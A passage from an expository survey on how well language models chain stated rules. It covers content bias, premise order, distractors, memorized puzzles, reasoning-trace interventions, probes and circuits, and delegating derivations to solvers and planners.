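| Valid | False | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid | True | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid | False | 98.0% | 100% |

The "content effect" is how much more accurate the model is when logic and common knowledge agree than when they conflict, averaged over valid and invalid arguments. For Qwen2.5-32B, it was about 35 points with direct answers and 10 with written reasoning. For Qwen3-14B, which its developers trained to reason at length, it fell from 21 points to less than two. Much of the bias therefore appears only when these models answer without written reasoning.

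People show the same bias. As Bertolazzi and colleagues note, psychologists reported in 1983 that people often accept an invalid syllogism if they believe its conclusion. Few would infer from this that people can't reason, so a content effect alone is weak evidence that a model can't. But the similarity doesn't show that models reason as people do, since different processes can produce the same errors. Whatever its cause, the bias is a problem for someone who needs a model to follow an unusual policy.

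A model that passes this test has not relied on common knowledge. It could still have relied on the order of the premises or some other surface feature, and ruling these out requires separate controls.

### Order and wording

The order of the rules in a prompt doesn't change what follows from them, but it can make a problem much easier. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) trained models to solve multi-step arithmetic problems without writing out any steps. The models were almost perfect when the premises always came in the same order, but models trained on shuffled premises reached only about 40% accuracy on five-step problems.

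People show order effects as well as content effects. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reversing the premises made most of the tested models less likely to commit certain fallacies, much as it does with people. A rule-follower with limited memory might well do worse when the rules are out of order, because it has to search for each one.

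Jiang and Zhai tested order and wording separately. Reshuffling the sentences changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. Rewording every sentence as well, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy", lowered accuracy by another 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and another 11.2 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. One example prompt printed in the paper has a sentence the wrong way round, which leaves the question without a definite answer. This error is unlikely to be widespread, because GPT-5.4 answered 99.4% of reworded problems correctly at high reasoning effort.

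Average accuracy can hide much of this instability. With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original problems correctly, but it got both the original and the reworded version right in only 56.8% of pairs. Longer reasoning made GPT-5.4 more consistent. On problems with up to 1,024 people, it gave the same answer to both versions 79.2% of the time without reasoning and 99.4% at high effort. But with 2,048 people, its high-effort accuracy was 94.0% on the originals and 65.0% on the reworded problems. The researchers also chose which sentences to reword differently at that size, so length may not be the only reason for the gap.

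Success on these problems would not prove that a model can chain rules. If Amy is at one end of the line, she appears in just one sentence. Once the model finds "Amy is in front of Bob", it can conclude that she is ahead of everyone else without working out the order of the others.

### Irrelevant rules and competing moves

In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 open-weight models chains of up to 128 rules. In each problem, one fact triggered the first rule, that rule's conclusion triggered the second, and so on to the goal. Most models scored close to 100% even on the longest chains. An early version had labelled the facts A, B, C and so on, which revealed the order of the chain, so the researchers switched to random strings.

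These problems still require no search, because only one rule applies at each step. The goal also follows in every problem, so a model that always answered "True" would score 100%. The researchers then added up to 128 irrelevant rules to a four-step chain, which lowered accuracy for only some models. These rules used unrelated names and none of their conditions held, so each step still had only one applicable rule.

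A test generator has to create real alternatives. It could start with the method in *QMFOL* (2026), which copies a necessary rule and replaces one of its terms. Suppose the route to the goal uses r → t. Replacing the conclusion gives r → x, a competing step that the model can take as soon as r holds. Replacing the condition gives w → t, which never applies if w is false but may mislead a model that works backward from t.

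A lone r → x is still easy to reject because nothing follows from x. The generator should extend it into a dead end about as long as the real route, so the model has to look ahead to choose between them. The generator should also include problems where no route reaches the goal.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that distractors resembling the question made reasoning models write more and answer less accurately. This fits Opedal and colleagues' finding that models use shared words to judge relevance. A generator can remove that clue by making the dead ends share as many words with the question as the real route does.

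Average accuracy can also hide the effect of distractors. When Jiang and Zhai added irrelevant people and relations, GPT-5-mini's accuracy hardly changed, but 14.8% of its answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be random, because the models ran with ordinary sampling, which can produce different answers to the same prompt. Repeating identical prompts would show how often answers change without distractors being added.

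### One changed rule

The controls described so far leave the correct answer unchanged, so a model could pass them by giving the same answer every time. A minimal pair is two problems that differ in one detail but have different answers. *Logic-RL* (2025) gives an example from puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie.

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Oliver says, "I am a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave." Whether Oliver is a knight or a knave, Zoey must be a knave. If Zoey says, "Oliver is not a knight," she is lying, so Oliver is a knight. If she instead says, "Oliver is a knight or I am a knight," that is false, so Oliver is a knave too. A model that recognizes the puzzle but overlooks the changed statement will get one version wrong.

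*Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) trained a model to choose among possible actions, using pairs of situations that differed in one condition, such as whether an exception applied. On new pairs, the model chose correctly in both situations 98.7% of the time, compared with 30% for the model without this training. The researchers did not call this rule-following, because the model might have learned how such conditions usually affect decisions without using the stated rule. To test that, they would have to keep the situation the same and change only the rule.

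*Conflict-Aware Fusion* (Bao, Fu and Witbrock, 2025) did change the rules. Three small models solved every original problem and still scored 100% after the researchers deleted a redundant rule. After the researchers deleted a necessary rule, the models answered every question correctly in only 25% to 29.5% of the problems. This is strong evidence that the models were repeating a learned pattern of answers. GPT-4o's score did not drop. It was 78.9% on the original problems and 81.8% after the deletion of a necessary rule. These scores may count individual questions rather than whole problems, so they are not directly comparable with the small models' scores.

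Tests that add a contradiction are harder to interpret because the correct answer depends on a convention. If the rules imply r and the prompt also says that r is false, Bao and colleagues count "False" as the correct answer to every question about the problem, while Islam and colleagues count "Indeterminate". In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Models without special reasoning training scored almost zero on the contradictory problems of Islam and colleagues, but the prompt had not told them how to treat contradictions. A forward-chaining program that never checked for contradictions would also have failed.

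Jiang and Zhai also used near misses in a second test, with if-then rules about invented words. When the goal did not follow, the problem still included a rule with the goal as its conclusion, but the chain of steps leading to that rule was broken at one point. A model therefore couldn't answer just by checking whether any rule mentioned the goal. The models answered without long written reasoning, and each problem appeared in two wordings. The table shows how often a model got both wordings right.

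| Number of rules | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.5% | 90.0% | 79.5% |
| 8 | 69.0% | 55.0% | 58.5% |
| 16 | 46.5% | 39.5% | 46.5% |
| 32 | 42.5% | 36.0% | 37.0% |

Always giving the same answer would score 50%, so the higher scores on small problems show that the models were using the rules to some extent. With 32 rules, though, all eight models tested were close to chance on the original wording. Larger problems had both longer derivations and more irrelevant rules, so the results do not show which caused the decline. The results are also weak evidence of how the same models would do if they could reason at length.

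### Remembered puzzles

A model may also recall a solution it saw in training. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 25 well-known puzzles and 149 variants with different answers. The leading models were nearly perfect on the originals. On the variants, o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Many of the wrong answers repeated the solution to the original puzzle. This is better evidence of memorization than the drop in accuracy, because ordinary reasoning errors would rarely match the old solution.

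Not all the variants test rule-following, however. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using a bridge or getting its fur wet. The question is whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. "Frozen" is the familiar solution, but the heat makes "bald" the better answer. The puzzle requires attention to detail and some background knowledge, but it has no stated rules to apply step by step.

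Generating new problems reduces the risk of memorization and makes it easier to keep the difficulty constant. But models can still learn shortcuts that work for every problem from the same generator, as the SimpleLogic models did. Training can also encourage memorization. *Logic-RL* measured how often models that had solved a puzzle failed after a small change to it. Training a model to imitate correct solutions made these failures increase quickly but improved accuracy on new puzzles only slightly. Reinforcement learning led to better generalization.

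### A test that combines the controls

We can turn the six-letter example into a small test of this kind. The facts are p and q, and the rules are p → r, q → s, r ∧ s → t and t → u. Three more rules, r → x, x → y and y → z, lead to a dead end. The question is whether u follows. Two further versions each change the condition of one rule to w, which is neither given nor derivable.

| Version | Changed rule | Does u follow? | Everything that follows, including the given facts |
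|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Yes | p, q, r, s, t, u, x, y, z |
| Necessary rule changed | q → s becomes w → s | No | p, q, r, x, y, z |
| Irrelevant rule changed | x → y becomes w → y | Yes | p, q, r, s, t, u, x |

All three versions have seven rules, including one that concludes u. The letter w appears in both changed versions, so its presence doesn't reveal the answer.

Each version would then appear in four forms, making 12 prompts in total: with random names, with random names and the rules shuffled and reworded, with rules that match common knowledge, and with rules that contradict it. Someone guessing "yes" or "no" at random would get all 12 right about once in 4,096 attempts, and a model that always said "yes" would never do so. But a model with 98% accuracy and independent errors would get all 12 right only about 78% of the time, so one wrong answer would not prove that a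 model is pattern matching.

For comparison, the researchers would give the model each version four times in the same form. If it got all 12 right much less often when the form varied, the presentation must be affecting its answers. They would repeat the whole test on hundreds of new problems from at least two generators, with longer routes and dead ends, and record results separately for each problem size.

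Asking the model to list everything that follows from the rules would help identify the cause of its errors. If it gives the original list after the necessary rule changes, it probably overlooked the change. If it gives the original list without z, it probably stopped a step too early.

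## What written reasoning and internal activity reveal

Comparing a model's answers to different versions of a problem can show what the answers depend on, but not how the model produces them. To study that, researchers examine the model's written reasoning, often called its trace, and the numbers it computes internally.

### Graphs of checked claims

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested four reasoning models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle, such as Tents, in which the solver places tents beside trees. Each kind had five puzzles at each of four difficulty levels. A program checked the solutions.

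| Difficulty | GPT-5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 83.8% | 77.1% | 77.1% | 69.5% |
| Easy for people | 69.5% | 53.3% | 56.2% | 44.8% |
| Normal for people | 58.1% | 44.8% | 41.0% | 21.0% |
| Hard for people | 5.7% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |

GPT-5 solved 88 of the 105 trivial puzzles but only 6 of the 105 hardest, although it wrote nearly five times as much on the hardest ones. Harder puzzles often have larger grids, so even a low error rate per step could account for much of the drop, as in the Tower of Hanoi. The scores therefore don't establish the researchers' suggestion that the models have fundamental limitations that more computation alone will not remove.

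To study the reasoning itself, the researchers turned traces into graphs. GPT-5.2 picked out individual claims, such as that a certain cell contains a tent. For each claim, GPT-5 mini then looked for earlier claims that implied it under a rule of the puzzle, and the puzzle program checked whether the claims were true. Each claim is a point in the graph, including those made on detours, and arrows lead from premises to conclusions.

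The researchers used the graphs to measure how directly a trace leads to the solution. Imagine that equal amounts of water start at every claim that does not rest on an earlier one, and that the water divides equally wherever the arrows branch. If V is the number of claims in the graph and C is the number needed to state the solution, the efficiency of the trace is

η = (log V − H) / (log V − log C).

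H, the entropy of the flow, equals log k when the flow is spread evenly over k claims. Suppose a trace has 100 claims and the solution needs 10. The efficiency is 0 if the flow is spread evenly over all 100 claims and 1 if it is spread evenly over only 10. If the flow has the same entropy as an even spread over 30 claims, the efficiency is 0.52.

Two of Qwen3's traces for the same Tents puzzle both reached the solution, but one was focused and the other included many claims that didn't help reach it, a difference that accuracy doesn't measure. Across solved puzzles, efficiency had almost no correlation with trace length (−0.05). Longer traces mostly contained more checking. Claims were more often true in traces where a larger share of the graph supported the solution (a correlation of 0.58), which suggests that many errors occur on detours. Like PrOntoQA's proof scores, the graphs separate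 false steps from true but useless ones, and they work on long, free-form reasoning.

The graphs cannot explain GPT-5's collapse, because OpenAI does not publish the model's full traces and the researchers drew graphs only for the open models. The extraction also makes mistakes. Of 200 extracted rule applications that the researchers inspected, 75.5% were completely correct. If these errors were independent, only about 6% of graphs with ten rule applications would contain none. The efficiency score hardly changed when other models did the extraction, so the method is better suited to comparing many traces than to diagnosing one.

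### Cutting, deleting and changing written steps

Even a perfect graph shows only what a model wrote. To test whether the model's answer depends on that text, researchers alter the text and check whether the answer changes.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested three open reasoning models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles. They cut the reasoning traces off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately, keeping only cases where the reasoning had clearly helped. The model's confidence usually jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. The jump typically came 13% to 23% of the way through the trace with Gemma 4, and 43% to 68% with gpt-oss-20b.

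The researchers then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. The model kept its answer in 61% of cases when they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. The steps before the jump therefore influenced the answer.

Changing half of the numbers in the later steps altered 28% of the answers, so Scalena and colleagues' description of those steps as having little or no impact is slightly overstated. Much of the later text also consists of checking, and a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, even if it would have caught a mistake had there been one.

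Deleting reasoning steps produces similar results. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, took mathematics problems that five models could rarely solve without reasoning. They cut each trace at the first point where it was enough for the model to answer correctly, then removed as many of the remaining steps as they could without losing the correct answer. On average, 18% to 31% of the steps were enough. The deleted steps may have been redundant, or the model may have been able to redo them internally using the steps that were left.

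A model may repair damage to its written reasoning if it can continue writing. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted false facts, wrong steps, random characters and unrelated text into the reasoning traces of nine open models. The problems included 326 logic questions that all nine models had originally solved, some of which involved tracking seven shuffled objects.

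Most models recovered most of the time, often after writing something like "Wait, no, that's not quite right". But recovering from a paragraph of Wikipedia text made every model's reasoning at least 50% longer on average. On mathematics problems, the most harmful edit was a paraphrase that kept the content but removed many expressions of doubt. After this edit, seven of the nine models wrote less, and accuracy fell.

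A reliable reasoner should reject an invalid step. But all the edits except the paraphrase changed only the latest step, so the models could still read their earlier, correct work. The experiment also used only problems that the models could already solve, so it is weak evidence of how often they catch their own mistakes on harder ones.

#### Search traces from the wrong maze

For small models trained on mazes, the written search did not matter in the expected way. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find routes through 30-by-30 grids. Each training example included a trace of A*, a search algorithm that explores the most promising cells first, followed by the route. A program could therefore check every step of a model's written search.

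The model trained on one type of maze found a valid route in 79.9% of new mazes of that type, and 97.7% of those routes followed a valid search. In a separate test, a model trained on a smaller set solved 16.2% of the mazes that needed the longest searches, and only about half of its correct answers contained a valid search.

The researchers then trained another model on the same mazes but paired each maze with the trace from a different one. None of the searches it wrote was valid, yet it found a route 83.3% of the time, compared with 10.0% for a model trained on routes alone. With a second type of maze, a model trained on swapped traces found a route 89.1% of the time, against 56.2% for one trained on correct traces.

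The swapped traces could not have taught the model to search the maze it was given, so its routes must have come from computation that the written search did not describe. Even an irrelevant trace may teach a model how neighbouring cells connect. Better answers after training on traces are therefore not enough to show that a model has learned the algorithm in them. These models learned only mazes, and the result does not mean that written steps generally contribute nothing to a model's answers.

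### Probes and interventions

Each layer of a transformer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token the model reads or writes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the fact r follows. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

To test whether a model uses information in its activations, a researcher has to change those activations. In the six-letter example, a researcher could run the model once with the facts p and q and once with p and w, so that t follows only in the first run. The researcher could then copy activations from one place in the first run into the second, a technique called activation patching. If the model now concludes t, those activations carry information that affects the answer.

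Probes can detect some answers before a model writes any reasoning. In one example from *MicroLens* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had "Canberra" as the top-ranked word at the question mark, long before it wrote "Australia" in its reasoning.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, predicted from reasoning models' activations whether they would use an outside tool, in some cases before the first word of reasoning. Pushing the activations toward the opposite decision changed the models' behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning then often justified the new decision, so it can be a rationalization. But deciding whether to use a tool may take very little inference, so this does not show that models work out the result of a long derivation before writing it. Theory also suggests that a single pass through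 the model cannot complete every such derivation.

### Circuits that chain backward

Researchers have traced something close to textbook backward chaining in a small transformer. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer model with 1.2 million parameters on trees of 16 points. The model received the tree's links in random order, along with the root and a goal, and had to write the path from the root to the goal without first writing out a search. It found the whole path in 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

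The first layer stores the two ends of each link together. Each later layer looks up the link that leads to the current point and copies that link's starting point. If the path is a → b → c → goal, successive layers find c, then b, then a. With five such layers, the model can trace the path back five links.

To test this account, the researchers replaced a layer's output with the output it produced for a different tree that had the same point at the same distance above the goal. If the layer passes on only that point, the swap should make no difference. For paths of up to five links, it made almost none.

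On longer paths, the model also builds pieces of the route at other tokens, such as commas, and joins them. If that is not enough, it uses a heuristic, favouring neighbouring points that are not dead ends. It can therefore chain steps correctly on one tree but make an educated guess on a deeper one.

The task is also easier than most backward chaining. Every point in a tree has only one parent, so the model never has to choose between rules that lead to the same conclusion. Each rule also has only one condition. The detailed analysis covered only one ordering of the links.

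*A Implies B* (2024) looked for similar mechanisms in three pretrained models, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. In a typical problem, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", A and D are true, B is false, and the model has to work out whether C is true. The models saw a few solved examples and then wrote a short proof. They got 70% to 86% right, but the two smaller models were tested only on "or" problems.

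The computation depended on a few attention heads, which look up information at earlier tokens. In Gemma-2-9B, some heads find the rule that concludes C, and others carry information about it to the position where the answer will begin. A third group finds the relevant facts, and a fourth selects the fact to write first. When the researchers reordered the rules, the heads that find the rule responded to its new position, which is direct evidence that the model was using the rule in the prompt.

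The researchers then let only 13 heads respond to the real question and fixed all the others at their values for a question about E. These 13 restored 94% of the model's usual preference for the right answer over the alternative. Leaving out any one of the four groups reduced this to at most 17%.

This mechanism starts from the question, as backward chaining does, and does little with the rules beforehand. However, the problems needed only one rule application, and the analysis focused mainly on the first word of the proof. The models were not especially reliable, even though their components had clearly distinct roles. Tiny three-layer transformers trained on the same task were almost perfect, although their components were much harder to separate.

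### Combining steps in groups

A model can also track a changing state without following the changes in order. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small language models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. After each rearrangement, the model had to give the objects' current order without writing any other steps.

Suppose the objects start as A B C, and the instructions are to swap the first two, swap the last two, and then repeat both swaps. Following the instructions one at a time gives B A C, B C A, C B A and finally C A B. But each pair of swaps moves the first object to the end, so making that move twice gives the same result in two steps, B C A and then C A B.

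The trained models used this kind of grouping. One layer combines pairs of rearrangements, the next combines pairs of pairs, and so on, so seven doublings are enough for 100 steps. The number of states a probe could read grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer, and patching showed the same pattern. If the models had simulated one step per layer, that number would have risen steadily. Li, Guo and Andreas found no sign of such step-by-step simulation, but they caution that although grouping predicts these patterns, the patterns do not prove that it is the whole mechanism.

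Some of the models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible arrangements, and then used grouping to find the right one. These models generally did worse on long sequences.

MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025) suggests that fine-tuning larger models such as GPT-4.1 would probably give similar results, because model size made little difference in the study. That is a large extrapolation from small models trained for one task.

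Pretrained models may work differently. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models a description of seven boxes, followed by instructions to add, remove or move objects, and asked what one box contained. In CodeLlama-13B, a probe applied at the end of the question was almost 90% accurate at detecting whether an object mentioned in the text was in that box. A probe for where each object was, regardless of which box the question named, was less than 30% accurate.

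The model apparently gathered the relevant facts only after the question appeared, without keeping a complete state. When an object was removed from a box, the model marked it as one not to mention, but did not tie the mark to that box. The model could therefore omit an object that had left one box and later entered another. Tang, Zhao and colleagues predicted several kinds of failure from this mechanism and confirmed them in the models' answers.

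#### Where other methods break

A model that reaches the right state without working step by step is not necessarily flawed. Combining rearrangements in groups gives exactly the same result as applying them one at a time. If a model did this and then wrote out every state, its derivation would be valid but would not describe how it had reached the answer.

The MIT models were nearly perfect on sequences up to about the length of those they were trained on, then failed abruptly on longer ones. Pythia-160M, the model used in most of the experiments, has 12 layers, which in principle allow enough doublings for thousands of steps. The failures therefore probably reflect what the model learned rather than a shortage of layers.

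Forward-chaining steps are harder to group because rules have conditions. In the six-letter example, p → r, q → s and r ∧ s → t combine into p ∧ q → t. But if a rule has ten conditions and three rules can establish each one, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. A forward-chaining program avoids going through these combinations by working out which facts hold before it applies the next rule.

Search adds another difficulty, because grouping shows where a given sequence of moves leads but not which sequence to choose. Gathering facts about one box suits search even less, because finding the possible next moves requires the complete state. Writing the full state after each step would help with both problems if the model used what it wrote.

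The best current models also have trouble with some kinds of state tracking. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models on long sequences of updates to variables. The models did well when each update set a variable to a stated value, even if it replaced an old one. They did much worse on long sequences in which a new value depended on the old one, as in x = x + 5, or on another variable, as in a swap. On the hardest problems, their accuracy was close to zero.

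The scores show where these models fail, but not what method they were using. The circuit and state-tracking studies above examined the internal activity of models with at most 70 billion parameters, most of them much smaller, so it is still unknown whether the leading models group steps, gather facts on demand or do something else.

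## What changes when an exact program does the chaining

Having an exact program do part of the task can also show where a model goes wrong. If accuracy then rises sharply, the model was probably failing at that part. Researchers have divided the work in several ways.

| Part of the task | Model applies rules | Model judges single steps | Model translates | Model writes search code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
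| Translating each problem into formal notation | Model | Not needed | Model | Already done |
| Choosing a rule | Program | Model | Solver | Search code |
| Applying the rule | Model | Model | Solver | Search code |
| Remembering facts or states | Program | Program | Solver | Search code |
| Controlling the search | Program | Program | Solver | Search code |

Some of these experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are now obsolete. Their scores are out of date, but the comparisons still show which parts of the task were hard for those models.

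### Finding a rule and applying it

In *Symbolic Working Memory Enhances Language Models for Complex Rule Application*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) used a program to find rules whose conditions held and GPT-4 to draw the conclusions. GPT-4 first translated every fact and rule into formal notation, which the program stored. In each round, the program looked for rules that matched the stored facts and passed them to GPT-4, which wrote the conclusions. The program stored these conclusions too and started the next round.

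In one family puzzle, Beverly is Louis's wife, Nicole is Beverly's daughter, Harold is Nicole's grandfather and Marie is Harold's daughter. The task is to work out how Marie is related to Louis. Under one rule, a wife's daughter is also her husband's daughter, so Nicole is Louis's daughter. Under another, a daughter's grandfather is her parent's father, so Harold is Louis's father and Marie is Louis's sister. But the same rules also make Harold Beverly's father, which would mean Louis married his sister. The system applied the rules correctly, but the rules don't account for in-laws.

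The researchers then changed who did each part. In the table, "alone" means that GPT-4 wrote an ordinary chain of thought.

| Arrangement | Family puzzles | ProofWriter, five steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 83.8% | 53.3% |
| Program stores facts, GPT-4 chooses and applies rules | 83.0% | 73.3% |
| Program stores facts and chooses rules, GPT-4 applies them | 92.3% | 74.7% |
| Program does all three | 90.6% | 52.0% |

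In the family puzzles, accuracy rose only when the program chose the rules, so GPT-4's weakness was in choosing them. In ProofWriter, nearly all the gain came from storing the facts and working one step at a time. That gain disappeared when the program applied the rules as well. This is probably because an exact program works only if the translation uses the same name for the same thing everywhere, while GPT-4 can still apply rules when the names differ slightly.

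The 92.3% also includes some answers from ordinary reasoning, because the system completed only 69% of the family puzzles by itself, all of them correctly, and used a chain of thought for the rest.

### A program that chains backward

*LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses a program to run backward chaining and a language model, PaLM 540B, to make each judgement. To establish u in the six-letter example, the program would prompt the model to check whether u is among the facts, and then to find rules that conclude u. After the model picked t → u, the program would prompt it to identify what that rule requires, then repeat the process with t. It would also prompt the model to judge whether the rule's conclusion supports or contradicts the goal. The program stops at a fixed depth and returns "unknown", so it can miss a longer proof.

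On ProofWriter problems up to five steps deep, accuracy was a relative 44% higher than with a chain of thought. A rise from 50% to 72%, for example, would be a gain of that size. On five-step PrOntoQA problems, the relative gain was 37%.

Kazemi and colleagues also read the proofs behind 50 correct chain-of-thought answers and found that only 28% were valid. In 48% the model had invented facts or rules, often as a shortcut to the right answer. LAMBADA's proofs were mostly valid. When the researchers tested the model's four kinds of judgement separately, it was worst at choosing rules. GPT-4 showed the same weakness in the family puzzles.

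When PaLM wrote its own backward proofs, without a program in control, they were much worse than its forward proofs. The benefit therefore seems to have come from the program, which kept track of what remained to be proved, and not from working backward alone.

LAMBADA also did better than Selection-Inference, a forward-chaining system in which a model repeatedly chooses some facts and rules and draws a conclusion from them. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that backward chaining suits language models better. However, Selection-Inference often derived the same fact more than once, which an exact forward-chaining program never does. Its worse results therefore reflect letting the model choose the steps at least as much as any disadvantage of forward chaining.

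### Leaving the whole derivation to a solver

In the third arrangement, the model only translates. It turns "each jompus is fruity" into ∀x (jompus(x) → fruity(x)), where ∀x means "for every x", and an exact solver works out what follows. In 2023, Logic-LM, a system of this kind, raised GPT-4's accuracy on ProofWriter by about 12 percentage points compared with chain-of-thought reasoning.

That advantage has almost disappeared on the standard benchmarks. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) compared the two methods using Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5. The solver changed each model's average accuracy over three benchmarks by between −0.25 and +0.63 points. All four models scored 100% on PrOntoQA with or without the solver.

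The solver helped more on new problems that needed up to 17 steps. Models using it were about as accurate as those using chain of thought up to five steps, then led by 5 points at 6–9 steps, 8 points at 10–13 and 14 points at 14–17. At the greatest depth, solver-aided models kept 76.7% of the accuracy they had at one or two steps, compared with 62.2% for chain of thought. If both methods had started at 95% accuracy, they would have ended at about 73% and 59%.

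The solver's logic does not get worse with depth, so the decline must come mainly from the translations. Deeper problems generally have more statements to translate, and the models sometimes defined a property inconsistently or filled in a rule with the wrong names. Translation errors can therefore accumulate much as reasoning errors do, although a mistake in translating one sentence doesn't necessarily cause a mistake in the next.

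The comparison was somewhat uneven. The translation prompts included three worked examples, while the chain-of-thought prompts had none. On the other hand, each method had only one attempt, while practical systems usually let the model correct a translation that the solver rejects.

Translation is also easier for a model than reasoning. With a solver, open models of 14 to 32 billion parameters nearly matched GPT-5 on the standard benchmarks. The smaller versions of DeepSeek R1 failed completely because they kept trying to solve the problems themselves instead of translating them.

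### Writing the search code once

Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024), in *Thought of Search*, asked GPT-4 to write two short Python functions for each kind of problem: a successor function, which lists every state reachable in one step, and a goal test. Ordinary breadth-first or depth-first search code then uses these functions with no further calls to the model.

For if-then rules, GPT-4's successor function returns a copy of the current facts for each rule whose conditions hold, with that rule's conclusion added. In the six-letter example, these copies are exactly the immediate successor states.

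With this code, breadth-first search answered all 4,000 PrOntoQA questions correctly in less than three seconds. It also solved all 502 Blocksworld problems, which had four or five blocks. An earlier system that called a language model throughout the search had answered 94.2% of the PrOntoQA questions correctly and given a correct proof for 78.8%.

GPT-4 needed an average of 2.6 exchanges to write correct functions for PrOntoQA and 3.8 for Blocksworld, with a person checking the code and pointing out errors. In one typical mistake, a copied state still shared parts with the original, so changing one could change the other. A programmer had to fix this mistake in the code only once, while a model that tracks states in writing can make a similar one at any step.

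The perfect PrOntoQA score does not measure how well GPT-4 reads problems. GPT-4 cannot have translated 4,000 questions in two or three exchanges, so the search code must have received them in a form it could already use.

Correct code can also be inefficient. When rules only add facts, the order of steps doesn't matter, but this search treats every combination of added facts as a separate state. If 20 rules with different conclusions could all fire at the start, it would have to visit 2²⁰ states, or about a million, to show that a goal doesn't follow. A forward-chaining loop would fire the 20 rules and stop. The PrOntoQA problems had at most 54 states, so the inefficiency hardly mattered.

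### Translating planning problems

In planning, a "formalizer" is a model that translates a description into PDDL for a conventional planner to solve. This separates interpreting the language from solving the problem, as *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) points out.

*Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared formalizing with direct planning on Blocksworld problems described in English. With 30 blocks, none of the three models tested solved more than 20% of the problems directly. As a formalizer, Gemini 3 Flash solved every problem with up to 100 blocks. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model, fell to 30% at 100 blocks, but translating one sentence at a time brought it back to 100%. It evidently struggled with the length of the description rather than the meaning of any sentence.

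Formalizing is often harder than these results suggest. The researchers supplied the conditions and effects of every action in PDDL, so the models had to translate only the initial state and the goal. Because the planner ran out of time on large problems, the researchers counted a translation as a success if it matched the reference exactly, even if the planner had not found a plan. Not all models plan so badly without a planner, either. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the Blocksworld problems that Corrêa and colleagues gave it in PDDL.

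*PDDLCoder* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for earlier systems. In its tests, formalizers scored at most 45.3%, while direct planners reached 74.5%. Its own formalizer, which uses external tools to check and revise the PDDL, did better than both. So formalizing does not always improve results, and much depends on whether the system can find and fix its mistakes.

A short description can also specify a huge problem. One sentence can describe a single stack of all the even-numbered blocks out of 10,000, but the PDDL version needs tens of thousands of lines. Jiang, Huang and colleagues had the models write a Python program to generate those lines. This was usually more accurate on large problems than writing the PDDL directly, and the models' reasoning stayed about the same length however large the problem was.

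### Translating laws and policies

*A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020) describes a set of US tax rules and cases translated by hand into Prolog, a programming language based on backward chaining. The program answered every case correctly, which shows that some legal problems can be solved completely if the translation is good enough.

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could write such programs themselves. The benchmark has 6,232 questions about US taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and housing law. The table compares models' accuracy on the hardest tax calculations and baggage fees when they answered directly and when they wrote a Prolog program for a solver to run.

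| Model | Tax, direct | Tax, Prolog | Tax, Prolog with examples | Baggage, direct | Baggage, Prolog | Baggage, Prolog with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33.5% | 44.4% | 15.2% | 37.8% | 18.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 44.0% | 33.1% | 28.4% | 40.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.7% | 27.6% | 17.1% | 29.9% | 2.5% | 77.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.2% | 21.9% | 21.6% | 6.2% | 5.7% | 85.8% |

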